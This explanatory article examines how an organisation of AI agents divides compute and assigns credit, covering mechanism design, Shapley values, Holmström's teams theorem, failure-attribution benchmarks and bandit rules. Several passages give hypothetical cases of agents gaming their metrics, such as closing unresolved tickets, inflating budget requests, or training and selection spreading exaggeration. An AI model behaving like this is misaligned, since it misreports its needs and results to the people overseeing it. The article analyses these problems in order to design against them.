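# Allocating resources among AI agents in one organisation, and giving them different objectives

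## What an organisation of AI agents has to allocate

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works on a task over many steps. It reads, writes, calls software tools, checks the results and picks the next step. An organisation of AI agents is a group of them that does the work of a firm, a department or a research team, usually with some people above it. Its resources are limited, so someone or something has to decide how much each member may use. It also has to judge its members, usually by giving each one a score. Economists have long studied both problems in human firms. The problems are somewhat different with AI agents, because a firm can copy an agent, rewrite its instructions or switch it off between tasks.

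A *sub-agent* does part of the organisation's work under a role, a budget and usually a metric. The *orchestrator* is the agent or ordinary program that splits up the work and hands out tasks and budgets. The *organisation's goal* is the outcome the owners want from the whole, and a *local metric* is the number the organisation uses to score, train or select one sub-agent. A sub-agent can do well on its local metric without serving the organisation's goal. For example, a support agent with a target for tickets closed per day can meet it by closing tickets it has not resolved, which leaves the owners worse off because they wanted satisfied customers.

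An imaginary company sells an invoicing program by subscription (all its numbers, here and later, are illustrative). Three sub-agents run it. Growth looks for customers, and its local metric is the number of new users. Quality tests and repairs the program, and its score rises as the number of defects falls. Cost looks for savings, and its score rises as the company spends less. An orchestrator above them has 36 units of compute to divide each week, where a unit is a fixed amount of model use. The owners want a business that earns money for years, which none of the three metrics measures.

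### What is scarce

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Developers generally charge for their models by the token, so tokens are the natural unit for an agent's budget. Processing tokens takes processor time, and a company cannot always buy more of it. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated trends in the world's capacity for running models and found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

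Single companies face the same shortage. Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes a platform on which many teams' agents examine suspicious emails using the same models and tools. The bottleneck is running the models, and adding workers does not help once a model's supplier limits the rate of requests. Part of the company's remedy is to investigate an email only once when it reaches many recipients, then reuse the result. Over two months in autumn 2026, the platform reused finished results for about 1.04 million duplicate requests.

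An agent may need money for advertising or servers as well as for tokens. Access to tools is limited for other reasons. A database can handle only so many queries at once, two agents editing the same file can spoil each other's work, and a prudent owner will not give every agent access to the payment system.

The organisation also has to allocate human review, which more compute does not supply and often uses up. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company that develops the Claude models, concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck for agents' output. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's coverage of the same study in *Is AI squeezing entry level tech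 jobs?*. Anthropic already rations this attention. One of its monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports.

Dividing resources is a different problem from assigning tasks. An orchestrator can match every task to the agent best suited to it and still waste half its compute, partly because an agent's ability depends on its budget. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens that models could use and describes capability as a curve over that budget, where others report a single score. The number and length of runs also matter. One long run gives an agent room for extended work, while many parallel runs raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

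Suppose Quality makes several attempts at one bug in parallel, and a test shows which attempt worked. Each attempt uses three units of budget and has an independent one-in-five chance of success. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The first attempt adds 20 percentage points, the second 16, the third 12.8 and the fourth about 10. Four attempts add an average of nearly 15 points each, but a fifth would add only about 8. The bug is clearly Quality's job, but whether Quality should get three more units depends on the *marginal value* of budget, which here means how much the next unit would add at Quality compared with Growth or Cost.

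### How far such organisations exist

Businesses run entirely by agents exist mainly as experiments, such as the office shop in Anthropic's Project Vend and the simulated organisations that Anthropic's researchers have studied. People are in charge of the large deployments. Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, gives figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint. Claude led 26% of the AI research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any measured area.

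In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. In research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted computing as capability work if it served safety and capability equally, so both figures are probably low.

A head count of 30,000 does not show that the agents form an organisation with roles and budgets, since they could be 30,000 separate helpers. Comparisons of working hours are also a poor measure of how much work or value agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees, but Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the count adds up the running time of agents and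 sub-agents and compares it with an assumed 40-hour week.

METR, an independent research organisation, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers control the development and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of models as assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Outsiders can check only part of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

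Smaller systems look more like a company with departments. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) records the advice of Clement Pang, who spent six months building a program for directing large numbers of agents. Pang gives each agent a specialty and its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. In one arrangement, a product-manager agent questions the user to write a specification, and a second agent's only job is to criticise that specification.

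People may not need to design any of this. Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers, had expected that groups of agents would need careful construction, much like a company. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* he says he got this wrong, and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do." If he is right, a model would take over the orchestrator's job from a human designer, but the allocation problem would probably remain. The model would still have to divide a fixed budget among sub-agents that have seen things it has not, and somebody would still have to choose the score it learned from.

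### Copies, merging and shared memory

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a much bolder scenario in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines firms whose workers and managers are all artificial general intelligences, able to do basically anything a person can do. Once such a firm has one outstanding engineer, adding another needs only the compute to run it, and the firm can copy a successful team as easily as an individual. Compute then replaces talent as the limit. The firm should therefore spend most where decisions are worth most, and Patel suggests this could mean $100 billion a year on the chief executive alone. That central model would send out specialised copies of itself and absorb what they learned, so knowledge would no longer get lost between departments.

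Patel is 25% confident that this roughly describes such firms, and he labels the essay loose talk. The essay is useful here mainly because it shows which parts of the allocation problem would have to disappear. He claims that a firm of copies has no principal-agent problem, the conflict that arises when someone acting on another's behalf has different interests or knows more. Copies of one model do share the same *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, and this may well remove much of the conflict found among people. But a firm that tells one copy to maximise new users and another to minimise spending has given them different objectives. Patel does expect the problem to get worse one level up, between AI managers who know everything and shareholders who know about as much as they do today.

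Shared memory would help with the other half, the knowledge that one agent has and another lacks. Today's agents mostly work from separate contexts, where a context is the text a model has in front of it at a given moment. Some builders want to keep those contexts separate. Wroblewski reports that Pang told an audience that code-reviewing agents that never saw the discussion behind a piece of code regularly spot an option the original agent had not considered. A firm that merged all its agents' knowledge might lose those second opinions.

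Patel also asks how such a firm would plan. It could spend billions on a central search through one-year plans, or it could let departments evolve by giving more capital and compute to those that perform well. He adds, following the essayist Gwern Branwen, that any internal planning needs to be checked against an outside measure of success, which for firms in a market is profit and loss.

### Private information and incentives

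Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for making joint decisions when participants have *private information*, which is anything they know that the rule-maker cannot observe. Such a rule is called a *mechanism*, and it turns agents' reports or bids into an allocation and, often, payments. An *incentive* is the difference a participant's choice makes to what it gets.

Growth has read the data on last month's campaigns and could make good use of 18 units this week. Quality could also use 18, and Cost 12. The orchestrator doesn't know these figures, so it asks. If all three agents answer honestly, their requests total 48 units. The orchestrator has only 36, so it cuts every request by a quarter, giving Growth and Quality 13.5 each and Cost 9. If Growth asks for 36 instead, requests total 66, and scaling them all down by the same factor gives Growth 19.6 units, more than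 it can use. Quality drops to 9.8 and Cost to 6.5. If the other two respond by inflating their own requests, the orchestrator soon learns nothing by asking.

A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if an agent does best by reporting truthfully. The proportional cut fails this test. An equal split of 12 units each passes because reports have no effect on it, but it leaves Growth and Quality six units short every week, and would do so even if a serious defect had locked customers out of their accounts. The hard part is to use what the agents know without rewarding them for misstating it. Even then, a report can be wrong because an agent can honestly misjudge its own chances.

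### What a score does to a language model

In the example, Growth was assumed to want more compute. A human head of department might want a larger budget for the status it brings, or to earn a bonus. A language model earns no wage, and an organisation can mostly solve the allocation problem without settling whether the model wants anything. It does need to know whether a score changes the model's behaviour, which can happen through the prompt, training or selection among agents.

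The orchestrator can tell Growth in its prompt that new users are its measure of success and that compute goes to whoever asks for it. Growth may immediately start to inflate its requests, because the model learned from a lot of human writing about people with targets and its developer trained it to follow instructions. Or it may honestly report how much it needs, because it was also trained to be truthful. The effect can depend on the wording, and it may disappear when the orchestrator deletes that text.

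In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If inflated requests brought more compute during training, and more compute raised the score, the model can learn to inflate its requests and keep doing so when no prompt mentions budgets. The company using the model may not have chosen this habit, because a model rented from a developer comes with whatever habits its earlier training produced.

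Selection can make exaggeration more common even if no single agent changes or knows it is competing. Suppose the company runs many versions of Growth with slightly different prompts, and one in ten asks for too much compute. Each month the company copies the versions that brought in the most users. With their extra compute, the exaggerating versions each leave twice as many copies as the honest ones. After four rounds, the ratio of exaggerating to honest versions has risen from one to nine to sixteen to nine, so nearly two thirds now exaggerate. Patel's departments would be under this kind of pressure, because capital and compute would flow to the best performers.

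This difference affects how much of the economic theory applies. A proof of incentive compatibility assumes that an agent finds and makes the report that serves it best. A model that only reads the rules in a prompt may not find that report, so a sound mechanism can still collect false figures. A flawed rule may also get honest reports for months, until training or selection produces behaviour that exploits it. A week of testing prompted models is therefore weak evidence about how a system will behave when the company spends a year training or selecting its agents.

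Every week, the invoicing company's orchestrator has to divide its 36 units among three sub-agents, Growth, Quality and Cost, each of which has more information about its own work than the orchestrator does. The orchestrator needs a rule for dividing the units, and the owners have to decide whether to score the three sub-agents on different metrics or the same one.

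## Measuring what each agent contributed

An orchestrator can reward good results only if it knows which agents produced them. In the invoicing company, Growth brings in a customer, Quality fixes the bug that would have driven the customer away, and the company earns one subscription fee from the work of both. The *credit assignment* problem is how to divide a result like this among the agents that produced it.

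### Four ways to assign credit

The simplest measure is each agent's *own score*, its local metric. The company can read Growth's new users and Quality's defects from its weekly records, but it can't tell from either number whether one agent's work makes the other's more valuable or harms the other's metric.

Scoring every agent by the *team's total* includes these effects, but an idle agent scores as well as a busy one. The *difference reward* scores each agent by its contribution, which is the team's total minus the total the team would have reached without that agent.

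The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, imagines the agents joining the team one at a time. Each agent gets credit for the rise in the total when it joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining. Write v(C) for the result of a group C and n for the number of agents. The Shapley value of agent i is the sum, over every group C that does not include i, of

|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

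The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of C come before i.

Suppose Growth alone would earn the company 30. Quality alone would earn nothing, because a well-tested program with no customers brings in no money. Together they earn 90. Growth's difference reward is 90 − 0 = 90, and Quality's is 90 − 30 = 60. The Shapley value averages what an agent adds over the two orders in which they could join. Growth adds 30 if it joins first and 90 if it joins second, which averages 60. Quality adds 0 if it joins first and 60 if it joins second, which averages 30.

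| Measure | Growth | Quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's total | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Difference reward | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Shapley value | 60 | 30 | 90 |

The difference rewards add up to 150 because the 60 that needs both agents counts twice. The Shapley value splits that 60 equally, so the sum always matches what the team earned. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) lists two more properties of the Shapley value: an agent that adds nothing gets zero, and agents that contribute equally get equal values. A Shapley value can also be negative, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses negative values to mark language-model agents that make their team's result worse.

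Now suppose the company runs two copies of Growth in the same market, and either one would earn the full 90 alone. Removing one copy changes nothing, so each has a difference reward of 0. An orchestrator that cut every agent with a zero would cut both and lose the 90. The difference reward correctly measures the loss from removing one agent while everything else stays the same, so the orchestrator should remove one copy and measure again. The remaining copy's difference reward would then be 90. The Shapley value of each copy is 45, the average of the 90 it adds if it joins first and the 0 it adds if it joins second, but this doesn't show that the company is paying for one copy too many.

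Neither measure gives the marginal value of an agent's budget. Quality's 60 comes from comparing the current Quality agent with having no Quality agent. Once the agent has fixed the serious bugs, another unit of compute may add nothing.

### What a local score needs

The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied how to give many learning programs scores that lead them to a common goal. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), their first statement of the theory, sets two requirements for a score. It must be *factored*, meaning that if the other agents' actions stay the same, an agent can never raise its score by an action that lowers the organisation's result. It must also have high *learnability*, so that an agent can detect its own effect on the score. Learnability is how strongly the score responds to the agent's own actions, divided by how strongly it responds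 to everyone else's.

An agent's own score usually has high learnability but is often not factored. For example, Growth can raise its count of new users by giving free accounts to people who will never pay. The team's total is factored by definition, but in a large team its learnability is low. Suppose ten agents work independently and each one's weekly result typically varies by 10. The other nine together typically move the total by about 30, so an agent that improved its own work by 6 could hardly see the effect in the total.

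The difference reward does well on both requirements. It subtracts the result the organisation would get without the agent, which does not depend on anything the agent does. Any action that changes the organisation's result therefore changes the difference reward by the same amount, so the reward is factored. The subtraction also removes much of the noise. With ten independent agents, the other nine agents' results appear in both terms and cancel exactly. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* gives this argument for large systems in general and reports that many simulations support it.

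The cancelling is only partial when agents depend on each other. For example, Growth's difference reward is 90 if Quality does its job and 30 if Quality does not. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states that it is usually impossible for every agent's score to be both factored and free of other agents' influence.

The Shapley value can fail to be factored. Suppose Growth stops passing customers' complaints to Quality and spends that time on sales. Growth would now earn 50 on its own instead of 30, but the two agents together earn 80 instead of 90. Growth's difference reward falls from 90 to 80 along with the company's earnings, while its Shapley value rises from 60 to 65. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide a fixed sum after the fact, but the difference reward is the safer score for training.

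Someone still has to decide what "without the agent" means. Wolpert and Tumer's version replaces the agent's action with a fixed default. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that the score stays factored whatever default the designer picks, but its size depends on that choice. If the company would earn 75 with a cheaper model in Quality's place, Quality adds only 15 over its substitute. An owner needs that figure to decide whether to pay for the better model.

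A different baseline is the average result over all the actions the agent might have taken. It is easier to learn from but harder to compute. COMA, a 2018 method for training teams by reinforcement learning, uses a counterfactual baseline to isolate the effect of each agent's action, according to the literature review in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

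### Holmström's theorem on teams

Economists have a well-known negative result about joint work. It comes from Bengt Holmström's 1982 article on moral hazard in teams, where moral hazard means the temptation to slack when nobody can see it. As Rasmusen (1987) summarises the theorem, no contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can induce them to choose the efficient levels of effort. It rests on four premises:

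- **Joint output:** Only the team's total is visible, so a member's pay can depend on that total and on nothing else.
- **Costly effort:** Working harder costs the member something.
- **Self-interest:** Each member picks the effort that gives the most pay minus cost, taking the others' effort as given.
- **Budget balance:** The members' pay adds up to exactly the team's output.

Suppose all members are working at the efficient level, where producing the last dollar of output takes a dollar's worth of effort. A member who slacks slightly could reduce output by a dollar and save about a dollar's worth of effort. To deter this, the contract has to cut that member's pay by a dollar. But because the contract cannot depend on who slacked, it has to cut everyone's pay by a dollar. With five members, total pay must then fall by five dollars, while budget balance allows it to fall by only one, so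 no contract can both deter slacking and balance the budget. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* proves this by writing the deterrence condition as an inequality for each member and adding the inequalities up.

Human firms can avoid this problem by giving up budget balance. Lecture slides by Baik describe an efficient contract in which members get their full pay if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short, and an owner outside the team keeps what they forfeit. Without such an owner, the team would have to promise to destroy some of its own output. According to the study notes *Holmstrom (1999)*, that promise does not survive renegotiation, and the other solution is monitoring.

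If the owner of an AI team can copy the whole team, restore its starting state and run it again without one member, the owner can estimate each agent's contribution, and the joint-output premise fails. A log of everything the agents wrote also shows far more of their work than most employers can see of their staff's.

The assumption of budget balance fails even more easily, because a training score is not money. The owner can score both Growth and Quality on the full 90 without having to find 180, so each agent bears the full loss from its own slacking. This avoids the theorem's result without any reruns, although the team's total is still hard to learn from. Budget balance applies again when agents divide something finite, such as the 36 units of compute or the credits in an internal market that passes payment backward along a chain of agents.

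The other two premises depend on how the owner sets up the team. A model does not get tired, but a score that deducts points for each token used penalises effort. Self-interest describes the agents well only to the extent that prompts, training or selection lead them to pursue their scores.

### Tracing failures to an agent

A language model can instead read the log of a failed run and name the agent responsible, which takes less compute than rerunning the team. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) named this task automated failure attribution and introduced a benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 teams of language-model agents, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method named the right agent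 in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *DoVer* (late 2025) reported that step accuracy was still only around 20% with GPT-5, even with an improved prompt.

Accuracy has risen considerably since then. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then checks whether the receiving agent used that information correctly. A model then uses these findings and the whole log to identify the agent and step at fault. In one failed run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the American presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. A record that the agent relied on the program would not show which of them made the mistake. Across the two parts of Who&When combined, BLADE named the right agent in about 64% of failures and the right step in about 47%.

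Current general-purpose models do about as well without a special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of Who&When, apparently about 91 failures. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in roughly 71% of them and the right step in 46%. It did worse on longer runs, finding the right step in 51% of a group that averaged nine steps and 36% of a group that averaged 29.

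Some published scores are much higher, but they come from failures that researchers manufactured. Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, has 12,326 failed runs. Its builders injected one error into a successful run and kept the run only if the outcome changed to failure (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes the labels very reliable. However, in runs from the agent system Magentic-One, BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of such manufactured failures but only 31.0% of natural ones.

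Injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and showed it only one step at a time, so it could not compare a step with the rest of the run. It found the injected error in all 311 runs of one agent system, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of them. In that system, the injection left all later steps without written reasoning. Models fine-tuned on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning. On a benchmark that mixes injected and natural errors, a similar word classifier was right on 65.7% of the injected errors and only 20.0% of the natural ones.

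A model judging which agent caused a failure, and at which step, is more accurate when it can see what each agent read as well as what each wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 natural failures with records of both. Compared with logs of outputs alone, the full records raised the model's accuracy from 54% to 66% for agents and from 17% to 30% for steps. The model also had the correct answer to the task, which a company often lacks. Without that answer, its accuracy fell to 59% for agents and 26% for steps.

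Part of the remaining error comes from disagreement about what responsibility means. Chen and colleagues' expert annotators, working independently, reached an agreement of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two groups also define fault differently. Suppose Growth advertises the wrong price and Quality, whose job includes checking adverts, misses it. Growth is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because it made the earliest decisive error, but Quality is at fault under Chen and colleagues' definition, because the team could still have recovered until Quality missed the mistake. An orchestrator that cuts budgets after failures would cut a different agent's budget depending on which definition it used.

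For budgets, the average over many runs matters more than any single verdict, and Zhang and colleagues found that attribution works better over many runs than on single ones. Suppose a judge is right two times in three and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other two agents. If Growth, Quality and Cost cause 60, 30 and 10 of every 100 failures, the judge will attribute about 47, 32 and 22 to them. The order is right, but Cost is assigned about twice as many failures as it caused. An orchestrator can correct for this if it has the judge's error rates. But if the judge tends to pick whichever agent acted last and the orchestrator doesn't account for that, reading more logs will only make it more confident in a wrong answer. Failure attribution also assigns no credit for successes.

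### The cost of rerunning the team

Reading logs is cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE's judgments on 1,228 failed runs cost about $1.90 in total, or roughly 0.15 cents per run. Rerunning a team is far more expensive. If the orchestrator gives the Growth, Quality and Cost agents 12 units each, computing their difference rewards takes three more runs, each leaving out a different agent. Every run uses 24 units, so the measurement uses 72, twice the 36 units the orchestrator has to divide.

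With n agents on equal budgets, calculating difference rewards uses an additional n − 1 times the total budget of the original run. Exact Shapley values require running every possible group of agents, which uses an additional 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 times that budget. For ten agents the multiples are 9 and 511, and for twenty they are 19 and 524,287. Randomly sampling some of the orders in which agents join the group uses less, but with ten agents each order still uses up to 4.5 times the original total budget.

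*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a method for training teams of language-model agents. It calls computing the exact Shapley value intractable, so the method instead masks one agent in a recorded run and credits that agent with the drop in the team's result. This is a difference reward, although the paper presents it as an approximation to the Shapley value. Two interchangeable agents would each get 0 under this formula, while the Shapley value would give each of them 45.

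One rerun is rarely enough, because language models give different outputs each time. Suppose a team succeeds on 60% of tasks with Quality and on 50% without it. Even after 200 runs of each version, the measured difference of 10 points has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. An owner would therefore want to measure contributions only occasionally, and on small tasks that are cheap to run.

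Reruns have also added little to failure attribution so far. Chen and colleagues gave a model a replayable copy of each system so that it could check a suspected step by rerunning the system from that point. Accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose from 65.9% to 66.7%.

Many results cannot be rerun. The company can restore last Monday's code and let Quality try again, but it cannot make last week's customers forget an advert. It could simulate the market, but the measurements would be only as good as the simulated customers. Or it could switch Growth off for a month in a random half of its markets. This would estimate the difference reward on real customers, but the company would lose any sales Growth would have made there.

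## Budgets set from the centre: past results and predicted value

An orchestrator has to set budgets for future work, but measured contributions only cover work the agents have already done. It can use them in two ways. It can fund the agents with the best past results, on the assumption that they will keep doing well. Or it can predict how much each agent would add with more budget and allocate the budget where the predicted gain is largest. Past results are a reasonable guide when several agents compete to do the same job, but a poor guide for dividing a budget among agents with different jobs, such as Growth, Quality and Cost.

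### Trying other agents or using the best so far

Suppose the invoicing company has two versions of Growth. Version A wins a customer in 60% of its attempts and version B in 50%, but the orchestrator knows neither figure, and each attempt uses a unit of compute. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Using the version that looks better so far probably earns more today, but trying the other may show that it is actually the better one.

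The orchestrator could try each version once, then always use whichever has the higher average. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that A fails its trial and B succeeds. The orchestrator would then use B, the worse version, permanently, because A's average stays at zero without another attempt and B's one success keeps its average above zero.

The *upper confidence bound* rule avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each agent's average. If an agent has made n of the N attempts so far, its bonus is C√(ln N / n), where the constant C sets how much the orchestrator explores. Suppose A has succeeded in 36 of 60 attempts and B in 22 of 40, and C is √2. A scores 0.60 + 0.39 = 0.99 and B scores 0.55 + 0.48 = 1.03, so B gets the next attempt despite its lower average. As the agents make more attempts, the bonuses shrink and A gets most of the attempts. In *Thompson sampling*, a common alternative,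 the orchestrator randomly draws a success rate for each agent that fits its results so far, then uses the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range of possible draws, so it sometimes gets the attempt.

### Successive halving

With many candidates and a fixed budget, the orchestrator can run a knockout called *successive halving*. For example, sixteen agents get one unit of the budget each. The best eight then get two units each, the best four of those get four each, and the best two get eight each.

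| Round | Agents | Units each | Units in the round | Running total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 15 |

The knockout uses 64 units and gives each of the two finalists 15. Splitting the 64 units equally would give every agent four, so the orchestrator would know much less about those two.

Luck can decide the early rounds. Suppose a unit covers one task, fifteen of the agents succeed on half their tasks, and the sixteenth succeeds on 70%. If the orchestrator breaks ties at random, the best agent is eliminated in the first round about a third of the time. A weak agent that advances by luck will probably not last, because each later round tests it on more tasks. If it and the best agent each did one task, it would come out ahead 40% of the time, counting half the ties as wins. Over 15 tasks each, that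 falls to about 13%. The knockout therefore corrects most cases where a weak agent advances by luck, but it can't correct the elimination of a good agent, because eliminated agents aren't tested again.

A slow start is a bigger problem, because better measurement in the first round would not fix it. Say one version of Quality spends its first two units reading the program's code and then finds five bugs per unit, while each of its rivals finds three per unit from the start. After one unit it has found none and the others have found three each, so the orchestrator drops it. After 15 units it would have led by 65 to 45. To keep it in, the orchestrator could start with eight agents, give them six units each and put the best two through to a final with eight units each. This also uses 64 units, and the slow starter leads by 20 to 18 after the first round, but the orchestrator tries only half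 as many agents. Hyperband, an extension of successive halving, hedges by running several knockouts, some with many candidates and short first rounds and others with few candidates and long ones.

Developers already use these methods to choose among agents. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) contains a version that keeps the half of the candidates with the highest average over all test questions so far and doubles the number of questions each round. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) adapts the method to software agents whose tests cost different amounts of money. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) uses it to pick the best of many scaffolds, the programs that surround a model and turn it into an agent. It keeps 30 candidates after 30 test items, 15 after 60, 8 after 120, and 1 after 300. After the first cut, this takes 3,240 tests of one candidate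 on one item, compared with 8,100 if all 30 candidates were tested on every remaining item.

A language model can also decide when to stop a run. In *LLMZero* (2026), which searches for good ways to train models, a language model compares each training run with the best finished run every 15 minutes and decides whether it can still beat it. It stopped 62.1% of runs early, which saved an estimated 40 to 60% of the processor time. Estimates like this don't account for any slow-starting runs that would have done well later, because nobody sees how a stopped run would have ended.

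### Competition among coding agents

Some of the clearest tests of bandit rules come from *evolutionary search*. A language model writes variants of a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best variants become the starting point for the next round. Most such systems set the budget for each line of search in advance. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) instead use a bandit rule to reallocate it during the run.

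Xing and colleagues began by showing how much luck is involved. They ran the same search ten times, with the same model and settings and 512 model calls per run. The runs reliably did well on a circle-packing problem, but on two other geometry problems, several got stuck at low scores. Developers often publish only the best of an unspecified number of runs, and the researchers point out that users can learn little from this about what a single run will achieve. An orchestrator that committed its whole budget to one run would sometimes pick one that gets stuck.

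Their remedy, BaSE, keeps ten runs going and uses a bandit rule to choose which gets the next call. Across eight combinations of model and problem, it raised the average score by 12.3% over the strongest competing method that used *islands*, which are separate populations of programs. On one of the problems where runs got stuck, BaSE with Thompson sampling scored 0.87, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. A single run that always built on its best program scored 0.68. Starting ten runs makes it less likely that all of them get stuck, even if each gets the same share of calls, and moving calls to the better runs may help further. A comparison with single runs doesn't separate these effects, so the 12.3% probably overstates what the bandit rule adds.

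*AdaEvolve* (2026) measures success differently. It funds each island according to how much the island has improved lately, and older gains count for less and less. An island that made a breakthrough long ago and then stopped improving loses its budget. AdaEvolve divides each gain by the best score on any island, so that a weak island doesn't get more budget for a small gain. In the paper's example, one island improves its score from 100 to 110 and another from 1 to 1.5, and these gains count as 0.1 and 0.005. If each gain were divided by the island's own score, they would be 10% and 50%, and the weaker island would be funded instead. When every island has stalled, AdaEvolve starts a new one.

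According to the paper, AdaEvolve beat open-source alternatives across 185 problems. Its lead over the strongest systems can be tiny, though. In packing 26 circles, it scored 2.636, against 2.635 for Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. For an orchestrator, the more useful idea is that AdaEvolve allocates budget by recent gains rather than lifetime averages. Recent gains are closer to marginal value, but they still measure what the last unit of compute added, and the next may add less.

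These systems need only one good program. *EvoAlloc* (2026), for example, defines the goal as the best score that the search reaches within its budget. A company can apply the same rule to sixteen versions of Growth, since it will keep one and lose little by dropping the others. It cannot run a knockout between Growth and Quality, because Quality earns nothing on its own and would lose in the first round. The company would then lose the 60 it earns only when the two work together.

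### The value of the next unit

To divide a budget among different jobs, the orchestrator needs to know how each agent's output rises with its budget. Suppose that with x units of budget, Cost produces output worth 10√x to the company, while Growth and Quality each produce output worth 20√x. For simplicity, assume that the total value is the sum of these amounts and that no agent's output depends on another's.

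The marginal value of a unit is the slope of the curve, which is 5/√x for Cost and 10/√x for the other two. If the slopes differ, the company gains by moving budget from the agent with the lower slope to the agent with the higher one, so all three slopes are equal at the best split. Growth and Quality must then each get four times as much as Cost, which divides the 36 units into 4 for Cost and 16 each for Growth and Quality.

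| Split (Cost, Growth, Quality) | Total value |
|---|---|
| 4, 16, 16 | 20 + 80 + 80 = 180 |
| 12, 12, 12 | about 173 |
| 0, 36, 0 | 120 |

Splitting the budget equally loses only 4%, while giving it all to one agent loses a third. When every agent has diminishing returns, a poorly informed orchestrator does much less damage by spreading the budget too evenly than by concentrating it too much.

The *average return* is an agent's total output divided by its budget. In the best split, all three agents have an average return of 5 and a marginal return of 2.5. Now the company adds Support, an agent that answers customers' emails and has 4 units of its own. It clears the inbox every week, which is worth 60, and has no use for more compute. Its average return is 15, three times that of the others, and its marginal return is zero. An orchestrator that rewarded high averages would move a unit from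 Growth to Support, and the company would lose about 2.5 every week. A bandit rule based on average results would move the unit too.

An orchestrator that knows the curves can find the best split by setting an imaginary price for compute, which no agent actually pays. At each price, it works out how many units each agent could use before the next unit was worth less than the price. At a price of 2, the three original agents would use about 56 units, which is too many. At 3 they would use 25, which is too few. At 2.5 they would use exactly 36, divided into 4, 16 and 16. Economists call the price that produces the best split the *shadow price*, and it is also what one extra unit of compute would be worth to the company.

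### Thresholds

The method works if returns diminish from the first unit, but some work produces nothing until the agent has used a certain amount. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a small language model solving mathematical problems. Its answers to a given problem were almost always wrong below a certain length, improved quickly beyond it, and then improved slowly or got worse. Giving every problem the same token limit therefore wastes tokens on easy problems and gives hard ones too few to be useful.

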